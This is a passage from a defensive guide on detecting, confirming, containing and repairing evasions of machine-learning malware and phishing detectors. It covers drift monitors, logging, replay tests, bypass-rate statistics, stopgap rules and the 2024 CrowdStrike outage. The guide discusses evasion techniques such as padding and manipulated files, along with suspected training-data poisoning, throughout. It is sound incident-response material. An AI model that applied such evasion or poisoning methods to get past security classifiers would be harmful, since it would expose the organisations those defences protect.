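A drift monitor compares current inputs with those from an earlier period. It may track the average value of each feature, the share of files that the parser cannot read, or the share that score just below the threshold. MITRE recommends this because a shift may indicate that someone has tampered with the data. The monitor needs only totals, so it takes little computing power, and it can reveal a large campaign that sends thousands of similar files.

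It is much worse at revealing a rare bypass. In the example above, 100 evasive files among ten million allowed ones can change any overall share by at most 0.001 percentage points. Counting only the files that score just below the threshold works better. If that count is normally about 2,000 a day, chance alone typically moves it by about 45, the square root of 2,000. If all 100 evasive files scored in that range, the increase would be a little over twice the usual variation, but a busy Monday or a popular software update could easily cause a larger one. If the attacker's files score as clearly harmless, this count will not include them.

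Responders cannot tell from a drift alarm alone what caused it. Apruzzese and colleagues note that most failures of the phishing detector came from natural changes that its developers could not have predicted. Responders trying to confirm an evasion must therefore test whether ordinary drift explains the failure. The alarm is best used to decide which inputs a human should look at next.

### Reports from outside

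Researchers, customers and other vendors may notice a bypass before the company that makes the product does. Receiving their reports takes little effort, but the company needs a public contact address and someone who can test claims quickly. A good report includes the input that fooled the model, the product version and the settings, because staff may be unable to reproduce the problem without them.

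Ordinary users are a less dependable source. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of 18 phishing pages that had got past Sigma's stricter threshold, along with two genuine pages. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that each page belonged to a popular brand. The survey did not mention phishing. The average rating was about 4 for the phishing pages and about 4.5 for the first five, which the researchers had mostly chosen as hard to recognise. People who knew a brand were slightly easier to fool. Because screenshots lack the context of a real visit, the study may understate what people would notice in practice.

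Yuan and colleagues surveyed 470 people and told them in advance to look for phishing. Half of them saw ordinary phishing pages, and half saw evasive ones, including pages from the set of 100 described earlier. Participants found the real evasive pages easier to recognise than ordinary phishing, perhaps because crude changes to a logo look odd to a person. User reports will therefore tend to reveal clumsy evasions, while a well-made page may fool both the model and the user. A company should make reporting easy but should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its filter works.

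### What to record beforehand

Nearly all of these signals lead back to a particular input and the defence's output for it at the time. Nobody can recover that information if the product did not keep it. At a minimum, the log should contain five things for both allowed and blocked inputs.

| Record | Why responders need it |
|---|---|
| Raw input | Analysts can examine it with other tools and run it through the model again. A hash, a short code computed from the file, identifies only exact copies. |
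| Score | It shows whether the input barely passed or passed easily, and so whether a review of borderline cases could have found it. |
| Features | They show what the model measured, and analysts can search them for similar inputs even after the raw files are gone. |
| Model version | Vendors replace models without much notice, and a newer version may give the same input a different score. |
| Final verdict | It shows what the whole product did, and ideally which component decided. |

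It is also useful to log the time, the account or machine, and the threshold in force. When a scanner returns no verdict, the log should say so explicitly, so that the entry can't be mistaken for a clean result. MITRE's general advice is to log the inputs and outputs of deployed models, but an analyst also needs the model version to be sure of reproducing the original decision.

Raw inputs take up the most space. Ten million files a day at an average of one megabyte come to ten terabytes, although a vendor needs to store identical files only once. Storing each file's features as a row of 2,568 numbers, as in EMBER2024, takes about 10 kilobytes per file, or roughly 100 gigabytes a day. A company that cannot afford to keep everything can store features for all files and keep raw copies for a shorter period, holding them longer for disagreements and a random sample. Emails, identity documents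 and photographs of faces also need strict access rules and a date for deletion.

Customers usually cannot keep this log themselves because they see only the verdict. MITRE advises developers to withhold scores from outsiders or make them less precise, because exact scores help attackers, as they did in the Proofpoint case. This advice is reasonable, but it leaves customers dependent on the vendor's records. The contract should state what the vendor logs, how long it keeps the data, and how quickly it will hand over the entries for a suspect file. Thirty days of records would have been of little use against the Californian fraud, which lasted more than a year.

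## Confirming the evasion and measuring its reach

Several other faults can leave the same log entry as an evasion. The analyst needs to know the cause before anyone changes the model, because retraining won't fix a wrong setting.

### Preserving and replaying the sample

The analyst first saves whatever will disappear soonest. In a malware case that is usually the file, because the intruder or a clean-up tool may delete it. The log entry, the cloud verdict and the settings at the time come next. The vendor also saves the model version, its threshold, the parser version and any allow-list. A hash of each item, recorded at collection, can later show that nobody has altered it.

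Customers can preserve much less evidence, and the vendor may replace the model before anyone investigates. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) therefore proposes "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties an output to the model version and configuration that produced it. Without such a record, an outside investigator has to assume that the model under test is the one that failed.

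Replay means running the stored input again through the exact model version that scored it. A collection of decision trees like EMBER2024's always gives the same score for the same features, so the replayed score should match the log. A mismatch suggests that the parser has changed or that the logged version is wrong. Whole products are harder to replay because they may rely on cloud services whose responses change. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that preprocessing, random seeds and hidden routing between models can also prevent a faithful replay.

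It helps to replay the file through the old model alone, through the whole product with its old settings, and through the current product. If the old model gives the file a high score but the product allowed it, another component or a setting overrode the model's score. If the old model passes the file and the current product blocks it, the vendor may already have closed the gap, perhaps without knowing it existed.

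### Checking the settings and the parser

Next the analyst checks whether the product scanned the file. The product may have skipped it because of one of the misconfigurations described earlier or because the file exceeded a size limit. A quick test is to take a harmless test file that the product normally blocks and put it in the same folder on the same machine. If the product allows it, the settings are probably at fault. If the product blocks it, scanning works there, although a signature alone may have caught the test file.

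The parser can also fail. Joyce and colleagues explain that when this happens in EMBER2024, all the feature values after the first 696 are zero. An analyst can therefore recognise the failure from the stored features. Subtler errors show up when a second parser, or Windows itself, reads the file differently. An attacker may cause such an error deliberately, as with the malformed-archive flaw of 2026, but the remedy is then to correct the parser's code.

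### Removing the suspected manipulation

If the settings and the parser are sound, the analyst makes a copy of the file without the suspected manipulation and scores both versions. A large difference is strong evidence that the manipulation caused the evasion, as it was for Skylight's copy of Mimikatz. The analyst should also remove a similar amount of unrelated material from another copy, in case any edit of that size changes the score. Both versions must still run and do the same harm, or the comparison is weak evidence about a real attack.

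Often nobody knows which part of the file caused the model's error. Explanation tools can help narrow the search by estimating how much each feature contributed to the score, but an odd-looking explanation is weak evidence of an attack. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained malware classifiers on six different mixtures of files and used a tool called TRUSTEE to build simple decision trees that imitated them. When they examined the top-ranked features by hand, they found that 85% to 90% had nothing to do with malicious behaviour and instead reflected file metadata, fragments of text, or packing. Packing means compressing or encrypting a program, and it is common in legitimate software too. An explanation that points to packing may therefore just reflect how the model scores every file.

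Mohammed and Zhang also warn that explanation tools can give different answers when the sample of files changes, so they repeated each experiment. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, treat explanations as a guide to inspection, not as evidence. They propose checking whether the top features correspond to documented malware behaviour, but note that a good match would make an explanation plausible without making the verdict correct. So far they have published a test plan without results.

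Other researchers try to recognise manipulated inputs directly. In *Extending XReason* (2025), a check based on formal explanations identified 1,731 (61%) of the 2,821 altered samples that had fooled a network traffic classifier. Because the check missed the rest, a clean result would leave considerable doubt. *NeuroTrace* (2026) describes detectors that examine how information flows through a model while it processes an input. Detectors trained on some attacks also recognised others, in both image classification and malware detection. This method requires access to the model's internals, which in practice only the vendor has.

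### Telling the causes apart

The results of these tests point to different causes.

| Explanation | Result that points to it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary miss | Removing suspicious material barely changes the score, and unaltered relatives of the file also pass | The analyst may have removed the wrong material |
| Drift | Recent, unaltered files of the same kind also score too low, and a model trained on newer data catches them | Drift can be sudden |
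| Poisoning | A model trained without the suspect data catches the file | The two models must not differ in other ways |
| Misconfiguration | The same product version blocks the file under the intended settings | An intruder may have changed the settings |
| Parser failure | A second parser reads the file differently, and the correct reading gives a high score | An attacker may have malformed the file deliberately |
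| Evasion | Removing one change restores a high score, and the same change lowers the scores of unrelated malicious files | Harmless software may contain the same material by chance |

A customer can usually test only for misconfiguration and has to ask the vendor about most other explanations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend stating how much confidence each finding deserves given the investigator's access. They also include the possibility that there was no attack and the model worked as built, which analysts may be slow to consider after a week of looking for an attacker.

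Drift is particularly easy to confuse with evasion. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, so a sudden fall in accuracy does not prove an attack. A lack of drift alarms does not rule out an attack either. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that drift detectors flagged some manipulated samples and missed others, depending on how the detector worked.

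Drift and evasion are confused partly because the terms overlap. In *DREAM*, He, Lei and colleagues (2024) distinguish drift caused by new malware families from drift within a family. They include new ways of disguising code in the second category, though a responder might call the same change evasion. Their system describes drifting files by behaviour, such as remote control, and lets experts correct those descriptions as well as the labels. Analysts could then examine over 80% fewer files and still bring the updated classifier to an accuracy of 0.9. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) takes a simpler approach, using readable rules to show which features of a family have changed. Either method could help an analyst see what is new about a file, but not whether its author was trying to fool the model.

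### Recognising suspected poisoning

The flood of ransomware variants on VirusTotal, which MITRE dates to 2020, shows how investigators can come to suspect poisoning. McAfee noticed a rise in reports, which could have meant a real outbreak, but the samples had identical compilation times and equivalent text strings. Programs that people built separately are unlikely to have identical compilation times.

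Evasion was an unlikely motive, mainly because some variants did not run and so could not infect anyone. These broken variants still received the ransomware family's label, so a vendor that collected them for training would have trained its model on non-working files labelled as ransomware. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, classes the case as "ingest poisoning" and places it in data preparation, before training begins.

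The evidence supports little more than a suspicion of poisoning. MITRE lists the culprit as unknown, and its account includes no accuracy figures for any model before and after the suspected poisoning. Someone only testing the tool that generated the variants could have left the same traces. To confirm poisoning, a vendor would have to train one model with the suspect files and one without them, then compare the two.

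That comparison should include manipulated malware as well as ordinary test files. Košťál and Jureček trained 99 classifiers on each of their datasets with varying amounts of mislabelled data. On one dataset, the classifiers' F1 score, a standard measure that combines missed threats and false alarms, hardly changed in most cases, but many of the same classifiers let through far more manipulated malware. A vendor that checked only its usual accuracy figures could have approved a poisoned model.

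### Estimating how often the bypass works

One confirmed evasion may be a fluke, so the analyst applies the same change to unrelated malicious files to see whether the method works more widely. Suppose the analyst takes 40 files that the product blocks, makes the change, checks that the files still work and replays them. If 30 now pass, the bypass rate is 75%.

With so few files, chance could easily have moved the result. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a plausible range:

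range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.75), n is the number of files (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 60% to 86%. If the team repeated the exercise many times with fresh files, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. If 300 of 400 files passed, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 79%.

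The team can fairly conclude that the method defeats this version of the product, with these settings, for more than half of all files like those it tested. The test doesn't show that 75% of all malware gets through or that 75% of customers are exposed. The interval is valid only if the files are independent. If all 40 are variants of one program, they amount to little more than a single test, and the true uncertainty is much larger.

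The choice of test files can affect the bypass rate more than chance does, which may have happened in the dispute over Cylance's rate. Suppose 20 of the 40 files originally scored just above the blocking threshold and the other 20 scored far above it. The change gets 19 of the borderline files through (95%) but only 11 of the others (55%). A team that tested only borderline files would report that the bypass almost always works, while a team that tested only obvious malware would report that it works about half the time. If one in five malicious files that customers face is borderline, the bypass rate for those customers is 63%.

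Malware can be much harder to detect in one collection than in another. In EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues tested the same kind of model on two sets of malware, each mixed with the same 303,000 harmless files. They used a measure that equals 1 when a model ranks every malicious file above every harmless one. The model scored 0.90 on malware from families it had never seen, but only 0.57 on files that every antivirus engine had at first missed.

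Measuring the bypass rate fairly also requires a baseline, because some files would have passed without any manipulation. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports a test in which researchers scored the same 111 malicious files with and without harmless padding. One model detected 98 of the files without padding and 56 when padding made up a quarter of its input. With padding, it missed at least 42 of the 98 files it had detected, or 43%. Counting all 55 missed files as bypasses would give a rate of 50%, but the model had missed 13 files even without padding.

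Detection also depends on the amount of manipulation. The most robust model in that test detected 91% of the files without padding, 86% with 5% padding and 63% with 25% padding. The drop from 91% to 86% was small enough to be due to chance. An analyst should therefore test the amount found in the real attack, and perhaps a larger amount, since an attacker can add more.

### Searching past inputs

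A retrospective search checks stored inputs for others that got through in the same way. The team needs to search separately for the manipulation and for related malware, because attackers can apply one manipulation to unrelated programs, as Skylight did, and can also disguise one program in several ways.

Besides ordinary hashes, analysts use fuzzy hashes, which stay similar when files are similar. Joyce and colleagues used one called TLSH to remove near-duplicates from their dataset, with a cut-off that earlier research had found to produce false matches 0.00181% of the time. At that rate, a search through ten million files would return about 181 false matches.

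Searching by structure can find related malware that superficial changes would hide. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) reports that structurally identical macOS malware sometimes received different verdicts because of such changes. Grouping files by a few structural features revealed malware that had gone undetected despite sharing much of its code with known samples. Searching outside collections can also help. VirusTotal (2025) describes how the security company Acronis wrote search rules for a type of malicious web page and found previously unseen variants.

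Suppose the team's search returns 480 allowed files, and reviewers find that 60 are malicious and were on 22 machines. The first figure is the number of possible evasions, the second is the number confirmed, and the third is the number of machines they reached.

Of the 480 files that match the pattern, 420 are not attacks and only happen to share it. The total mainly shows how much work the review will take. A rule that blocked the pattern would also stop those 420 files.

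The 60 files are malicious inputs that the product allowed, but some may be ordinary misses. To call them all evasions, the team would have to remove the manipulation from each and see whether its score rises.

The 22 machines received a malicious file. Investigators still have to find out whether anyone opened it, whether another defence stopped it and what the intruder did next. More machines may have received it, because the search covers only those whose records survive.

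The count of 60 is also a minimum, since the search may miss some malicious files. The team can test the search by planting the 30 altered files from its earlier experiment among the stored inputs. If the search finds 24 of them (80%), the true number may be nearer 75. Even that is probably too low, because the team knows its own files better than the attacker's.

The 75% bypass rate can be used to estimate how many of the attacker's files were blocked. It would be a mistake to multiply the 60 files by this rate, since all 60 got through. If the attacker's files pass 75% of the time, 60 successes imply about 80 attempts, so the log should show about 20 blocked files with the same manipulation, or about 10 to 40 using the ends of the interval for the rate. If the log shows none, the attacker may have tested the files privately and sent only those that passed.

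Reviewers with limited time also have to decide which of the 480 files to open first. Alharbi and Syed propose ranking files by the model's estimate that they are malicious, which makes sense for routine work. After a bypass, this ranking would put the most successful evasions at the bottom of the list. Alharbi and Syed acknowledge that they do not test their framework against manipulation. A better ranking would use evidence that doesn't come from the bypassed model, such as what each file does when it runs.

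Search rules need testing on harmless files too. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* describes a screen that recognised all 14 attack strings it was designed to find. On a larger set of files, however, it flagged 16.67% of the harmless ones and only 2.00% of the malicious ones, so a match in that set made a file less likely to be malicious.

### Rating the severity

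The vendor and its customers use a severity rating to decide how quickly to act. The rating should reflect how many customers the method can reach, how much effort an attacker needs, how reliably the method works, which other defences remain and how much harm the method has already done.

In the example, the known harm is limited to at most 60 malicious files on 22 machines, but the potential reach is much greater if every customer runs the same model. An attacker who can reuse one simple change needs little skill, and with a 75% success rate, at least one of two or three attempts will usually succeed if the results are independent. The protection provided by the remaining layers is the least certain factor. If behaviour monitoring stopped the malware on all 22 machines, the danger is smaller, but customers who have switched that monitoring off are still exposed.

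The potential danger and the harm already done deserve separate ratings, because the vendor and the customer are dealing with different incidents. Red Hat rates flaws in the AI models it supplies from low to critical, but it assesses only the flaw itself, so the rating does not change when someone releases a working attack. This keeps ratings stable and comparable, but a customer deciding how urgently to respond also needs to know whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

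Microsoft has revised its criteria for flaws in machine-learning systems several times. The original version, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), explicitly included causing a malicious example to go undetected. Microsoft later presented those criteria as a tool for incident responders, and reported that 25 of the 28 businesses it surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

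Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) replaced the test of a wrong output with a stricter one, which required a clear change to valid inputs that consistently caused errors and had a demonstrable effect on security. Microsoft did not say how often counts as "consistently", but a replay of 40 files with an interval is the kind of evidence needed to meet this test.

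Microsoft's current severity scheme calls evasion "input perturbation" and rates it mainly by its consequences and partly by how easy it is to exploit. A flaw is rated critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the flaw is rated important, one step lower. The scheme also lists the ability to influence the model's output, apparently without a severity rating. It no longer has the poisoning category that the 2023 version introduced.

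These criteria suit an AI assistant that handles a user's data better than they suit a malware filter. When a filter passes a malicious file, the immediate result is only a wrong output, which might not be rated at all. The theft happens later, when the malware runs. If the analyst counts that later harm, the flaw in the example would probably rate as important, because someone usually has to open the file. Counting it makes more sense, since the filter exists to prevent it.

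## Containing the damage while the model is still blind

A better model would not remove an intruder who is already on the 22 machines in the earlier example, so containing the customer's intrusion comes before fixing the vendor's blind spot. Microsoft says responders are right to start with containment in AI incidents generally, even though it considers AI failures harder to trace than ordinary software faults.

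### Removing the intruder

The response team first isolates the affected machines by cutting them off from everything except its own tools. It also ends open sessions on any account the intruder may have used and changes the account's password. If the bypass let in a fraudster instead of malware, the team freezes the affected account and holds its payments.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment and recording each action. In a malware case, this mostly affects the order of the steps. Disconnecting a machine from the network leaves its memory intact, but switching it off erases the memory, and reinstalling its operating system erases the disk. If an intruder is already encrypting files, the team should disconnect the machine first and copy it afterwards.

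An intruder who sees one machine drop off the network may move faster on the others, so a team that knows of several compromised machines usually isolates them together. It should not wait until it has found every one. It should also avoid shutting down more than it needs to. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations that don't understand the scope of an AI incident may suspend whole systems unnecessarily.

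A clean scan from the product that missed the original file is poor evidence that a machine is safe. The team needs other grounds for reconnecting it, such as a check of its network connections or the programs it starts, a scan by an unrelated product or, most reliably, a fresh installation.

### Comparing the stopgaps

Until the model is fixed, anyone who knows the method can still evade it. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World (2020)* pointed out that even routine countermeasures, such as patching software, are hard to apply to modern machine learning. Cylance changed its cloud model in three days, but a vendor that has to collect data and retrain may need weeks. In the meantime, responders can change the system around the model. Raff and colleagues complain that earlier work on managing such attacks concentrated on defences within machine learning and neglected changes to the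 larger system.

| Stopgap | Typical speed | Coverage | False positives | What the attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule matching the known manipulation | Hours | High for this method, none for others | Few, if the team tests it on harmless files | That someone has found the method and, by trial and error, what the rule matches |
| Lower threshold | Minutes, if the product has the setting | Only files that score close to the old threshold | Many | That the product is stricter, but not why |
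| Earlier model | Hours, if the vendor kept it | Good only if the blind spot is recent | Those of the older version | Little at first, but old weaknesses return |
| Second model | Minutes if it already runs, weeks if it is new | Files that do not fool both models | Its own, added to the first model's | Little, unless the product shows which model decided |
| Human review | Hours | Whatever reviewers have time for | Few | Little, if the answer comes late |
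| Query limits and hidden scores | Hours | None against a method the attacker already has | None, but legitimate testers suffer | Less than before |
| Taking the model out of the decision | Minutes | Depends on what replaces it | None to very many | That the defence has changed |

### Working out the cost of a lower threshold

Suppose a company checks 2,000,000 files a day. Of these, 2,000 are malicious, and 100 of the malicious files are evasive and currently get through. The product wrongly blocks 0.01% of the harmless files, or about 200 a day. Lowering the threshold raises that rate to 0.1% and catches 40 of the evasive files:

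extra false alarms = 1,998,000 × (0.1% − 0.01%) ≈ 1,800

false alarms per evasive file caught = 1,800 / 40 = 45

Checking 1,800 alarms at five minutes each takes 150 hours, a day's work for about 19 analysts. If nobody checks them, the company's staff lose access to 1,800 harmless files every day.

This calculation slightly understates the benefit of the lower threshold, which also catches some malicious files that the model missed for reasons other than the bypass. If the model had been missing 100 of the other 1,900 malicious files and now catches 50 of them, the total rises to 90 catches and the number of false alarms per catch falls to 20. But a lower threshold doesn't help against files that score as clearly harmless, such as Skylight's copy of Mimikatz.

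A narrow rule does much better at first. In the same example, it catches 90 of the 100 evasive files and causes 20 false alarms, fewer than one for every four catches. Lowering the threshold as well would then add too many false alarms for the few extra files it catches. Only ten evasive files a day still get past the rule, so if the lower threshold catches 40% of those, the company catches four more files but gets about 1,800 more false alarms, or 450 per extra catch.

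The rule's advantage lasts only until the attacker changes method. Suppose the repair takes two weeks. A rule that works for five days and then catches nothing stops 450 files in total, while the lower threshold stops 560 over the two weeks but raises about 25,000 false alarms. The rule has to work for seven days to stop more files than the lower threshold. This comparison assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the lower threshold, but anyone with a copy of the product can test files against both the rule and the threshold.

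The team should therefore count the rule's catches every day. If they fall from 90 to almost none, the attacker may have given up or found a variation that the rule doesn't match. The team can find out by running a new retrospective search, and the lower threshold may be worth the extra false alarms while that search runs.

### Writing a rule that does little harm

A rule should match the manipulation itself. Blocking the file's hash takes minutes, but an attacker can produce a slightly different copy just as quickly. A rule that is too broad blocks harmless files that share the pattern, which made up 420 of the 480 files in the earlier search.

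Microsoft had this problem from 5 to 12 February 2026. According to a copy of its service notice, *EX1227432* (2026), its email service Exchange Online quarantined legitimate messages after the company updated a rule about web addresses to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that its criteria keep changing because attackers have become better at avoiding detection.

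Microsoft could undo the mistake by releasing the messages, because the rule had quarantined them instead of deleting them. An emergency rule should always quarantine what it catches, and the team should first test it on a day or more of stored harmless files. The team can also run the rule on live files for an hour without blocking anything, which gives the attacker no hint. In the example, about four evasive files that the rule would have stopped get through during that hour.

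### Using another model

When a new version of a model malfunctions, the standard remedy is to restore an earlier one. In April 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online began sending Gmail users' messages to the junk folder because they resembled spam. The news site Digitpatrox reported that the fault began on 25 April and that Microsoft had restored the previous version by 1 May. Days earlier, a model in the same service wrongly flagged messages containing Adobe web addresses for about two days, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*.

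These were false positives, and reverting to the previous version makes sense for such faults because it did not have them. Reverting may not help against an evasion, because the older model may have the same blind spot or a worse one. Košťál and Jureček found the 2018 EMBER model significantly easier to evade than modern classifiers. None of the tools they tried appeared able to fool advanced classifiers within reasonable limits on time and file size. A vendor that reverted to a model of that age to stop one evasion could become vulnerable to many others.

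Rolling back to an earlier model is more likely to help if the latest training caused the problem, for instance through poisoned data. The vendor can check by running the confirmed evasive files and a recent sample of ordinary malware through each stored version. If the previous version catches 95 of the 100 evasive files but misses 300 more of the ordinary ones than the current version does, rolling back would leave customers worse off.

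Adding a second model avoids that exchange because the first one keeps running. As with detection, the second model helps most if it measures something different. Even many engines can fail together, and every engine on VirusTotal missed some files at first. Joyce and colleagues write that such files stay undetected until vendors update their products with new signatures. This is a reason to hold unfamiliar files for a while and scan them again before release. How long to hold them is unclear, because the researchers waited at least 30 days before the rescans they used, and some products may have recognised the files much sooner.

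### Human review and what the attacker sees

The narrow rule matches 110 of the day's two million files, which is few enough for people to review. At five minutes each, reviewers need a little over nine hours to check them all and can return the 20 harmless files to their owners. Unlike the pages in Sigma's queue, these files have to stay inaccessible until they have been reviewed.

Review also delays the attacker in finding out whether a file was caught. An attacker who sees a file blocked within a second can change it and try again immediately. If the product accepts the file and quarantines it some hours later, each attempt takes the attacker much longer. Keeping the rule on the vendor's servers also limits what an attacker can learn, because only the rule's results are visible. An attacker can take apart a rule that the vendor sends to every customer's machine.

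Limiting queries and hiding scores slows an attacker's search for the next bypass method. Neither measure stops the current one, so a rule is still needed to block it. Both also make the product harder for honest customers to test, so the vendor should give them another way to get details.

### Taking the model out of the decision

Switching off a malware filter's model usually makes matters worse. In the example, the model blocks about 1,800 of the 1,900 malicious files that are not evasive. Without it, those 1,800 files reach the remaining layers, and the 100 evasive files still get through.

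It makes more sense to remove only the model's power to allow files. The model still blocks files with high scores, but a file with a low score now also needs a trusted publisher's signature, a long record of harmless use or a person's approval. This holds back evasive files however they fool the model, unless the attacker can also fake the other evidence. But if 1% of the company's files lack such evidence, it would also hold 20,000 files a day. Few companies could tolerate that everywhere, but many could for a few hours on their most important servers.

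Identity checks are easier for staff to take over. An agency whose face-matching model accepts wigs and forged licences can send doubtful applicants to a member of staff, though this means longer queues for honest applicants. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists this kind of manual fallback among the things incident response must support, along with quarantine, coordination with vendors and keeping the service running. Staff can take over only if they still have the skills and means to do the work.

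### When the emergency update causes the outage

Antivirus software runs with deep access to the operating system, so a faulty update can do more damage than the malware it is meant to stop. For example, on 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Neither an attacker nor a machine-learning model caused that outage.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company sent out changes by two routes. Its trained models came with new versions of the sensor, the program on customers' machines. CrowdStrike tested each version on its own computers, then released it to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second route delivered Rapid Response Content, which contained patterns of suspicious behaviour written by the company's engineers.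 Those updates came from the cloud without a staged rollout, and customers had much less control over them.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault arose because one type of pattern had 21 fields but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier patterns accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the patterns released on 19 July required a particular match there, so the sensor tried to read a value beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the pattern because the tool was written for 21 values, and all the automated tests during development had accepted anything in the last field.

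CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had reached about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and it disrupted hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it, but many others were already stuck restarting. The number of Windows sensors online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

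This was a routine update. A vendor rushing to close a bypass would use the same kind of fast route, with less time for tests and more pressure to skip them. CrowdStrike also said it trusted the new patterns partly because earlier ones of the same type had worked, and an engineer who has shipped hundreds of emergency rules without trouble could easily reason the same way.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged deployment for these updates. Each update goes to a small test group and then to progressively larger ones, with a wait at every step, and the company withdraws it if machines crash or false positives surge. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. A customer who waits is safer from a faulty update but stays exposed to the bypass for longer.

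Even a short trial of the narrow rule in the example is worthwhile. One per cent of the machines check about 830 files an hour, so a badly written rule that blocks 1% of harmless files would cause about eight false alarms an hour, enough for someone to notice. The trial cannot confirm that the true rate is only 20 false alarms a day among two million files, so the team also needs the test on stored files.

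### Who may switch a model off

Responders often make these decisions at night, with incomplete evidence, and each decision can stop legitimate work. Under the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of duties, the incident commander consults the legal department about taking a model offline. This is reasonable for a planned shutdown but too slow during an attack, unless the lawyers have agreed the conditions beforehand. The framework also calls for organisations to specify who may disable a model or return to an earlier one, and to settle standard fallback modes in advance.

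One workable arrangement is to decide who can approve a measure by how much disruption it could cause. The analyst on duty could switch on a tested rule that quarantines files. The incident commander could lower the threshold for a day. Stopping the model from allowing files would need approval from the manager whose work would be interrupted, or from a named deputy who can be reached at any hour.

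Every stopgap should also have an owner and an expiry date. Stopgaps tend to stay in place after people forget why they were added, as may have happened with the game on Cylance's allow-list.

When a company buys its defence, only the vendor can change the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, divides the work accordingly. Organisations that use an AI system can disable affected applications, contain compromised connections and coordinate with the vendor. The vendor can retrain the model, roll back to a safe version or cut off access to it.

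Customers of a security product can act before the vendor repairs the model, and waiting leaves the attacker free to use the same method again. Many products let customers add their own block rules, raise the sensitivity and switch protections from alerting to blocking. Customers can also send email attachments through an unrelated scanner, or allow only approved programs on important servers. They should tell the vendor exactly what got through and ask whether a cloud rule is already active, which version contains it, and whether the vendor will search its records for related files.

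### How ready organisations are

Early evidence suggested that hardly anyone had made such arrangements. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. The earlier figure of 25 in 28 without the right tools comes from this Microsoft survey, although its detailed results count only 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Some organisations that rented their models expected the provider to handle security, and the researchers noted that the industry still lacked response playbooks for attacks on models.

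Three years later, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, looked for the reasons. They interviewed 21 people who built models or prepared data for them. None monitored their models for attacks, and only one had put a defence in place. Responsibility was mostly undefined. Asked who should protect the models, four participants gave different answers, naming the security programmer, the web developers, the security or IT staff, and the owner of the company.

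Teams also worked separately. One data scientist and manager in banking said of the security team, "We have never worked on a project together." Some data scientists did not know how colleagues had collected or checked their data, even though an attack may begin at those stages and show its effects only in the finished model. During an incident, a company organised this way would first have to find out who understands the model and who is allowed to change it.

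The study explains how responsibility gets lost but does not show how often, because Mink and colleagues recruited through the freelance platform Upwork and did not aim for a representative sample. Most participants worked on tasks such as sales forecasts, where attackers are a remote concern. The only participant who reported having security experts on the machine-learning side worked in defence intelligence. Antivirus vendors face attackers every day and are probably better organised too, so the findings apply more directly to companies that build their own fraud or identity checks.

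Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models. They found no statistically significant link between such concern and a background in machine learning. With so few participants, some of whom were recruited through a security conference in 2023, a few different answers could have changed the result. Still, it agrees with the interviews, in which the people who could change a model were often not those who thought about attackers.

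In a much larger poll, ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 people how fast their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 32% believed it could do so within an hour, 7% said it would take longer, and 56% did not know. Asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 28% named the board or executives and 20% did not know.

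Just 12% of respondents to an ISACA survey said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). Another 39% did not know whether one existed. Some of them may work in jobs, such as privacy or audit, where they would not need to know. ISACA also sells courses and certificates in managing AI risk, so it benefits from bad news on the subject.

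The poll asked about AI systems in general, and a fast shutdown is a better sign of readiness for a chatbot than for a malware filter. A company that can switch off its filter within an hour but has no replacement is not ready for a bypass. A more useful drill would give the night shift a malicious file that the filter has let through and time how long they take to isolate the machine, switch on a tested rule and reach someone at the vendor.

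## Repairing the model and testing the repair

A stopgap works only until the attacker changes methods, so the vendor also has to repair the model. Researchers have tested several kinds of repair, mostly on Windows and Android malware detectors. None of them stops every evasion, and most make the model less accurate on unaltered files.

### Retraining on captured samples

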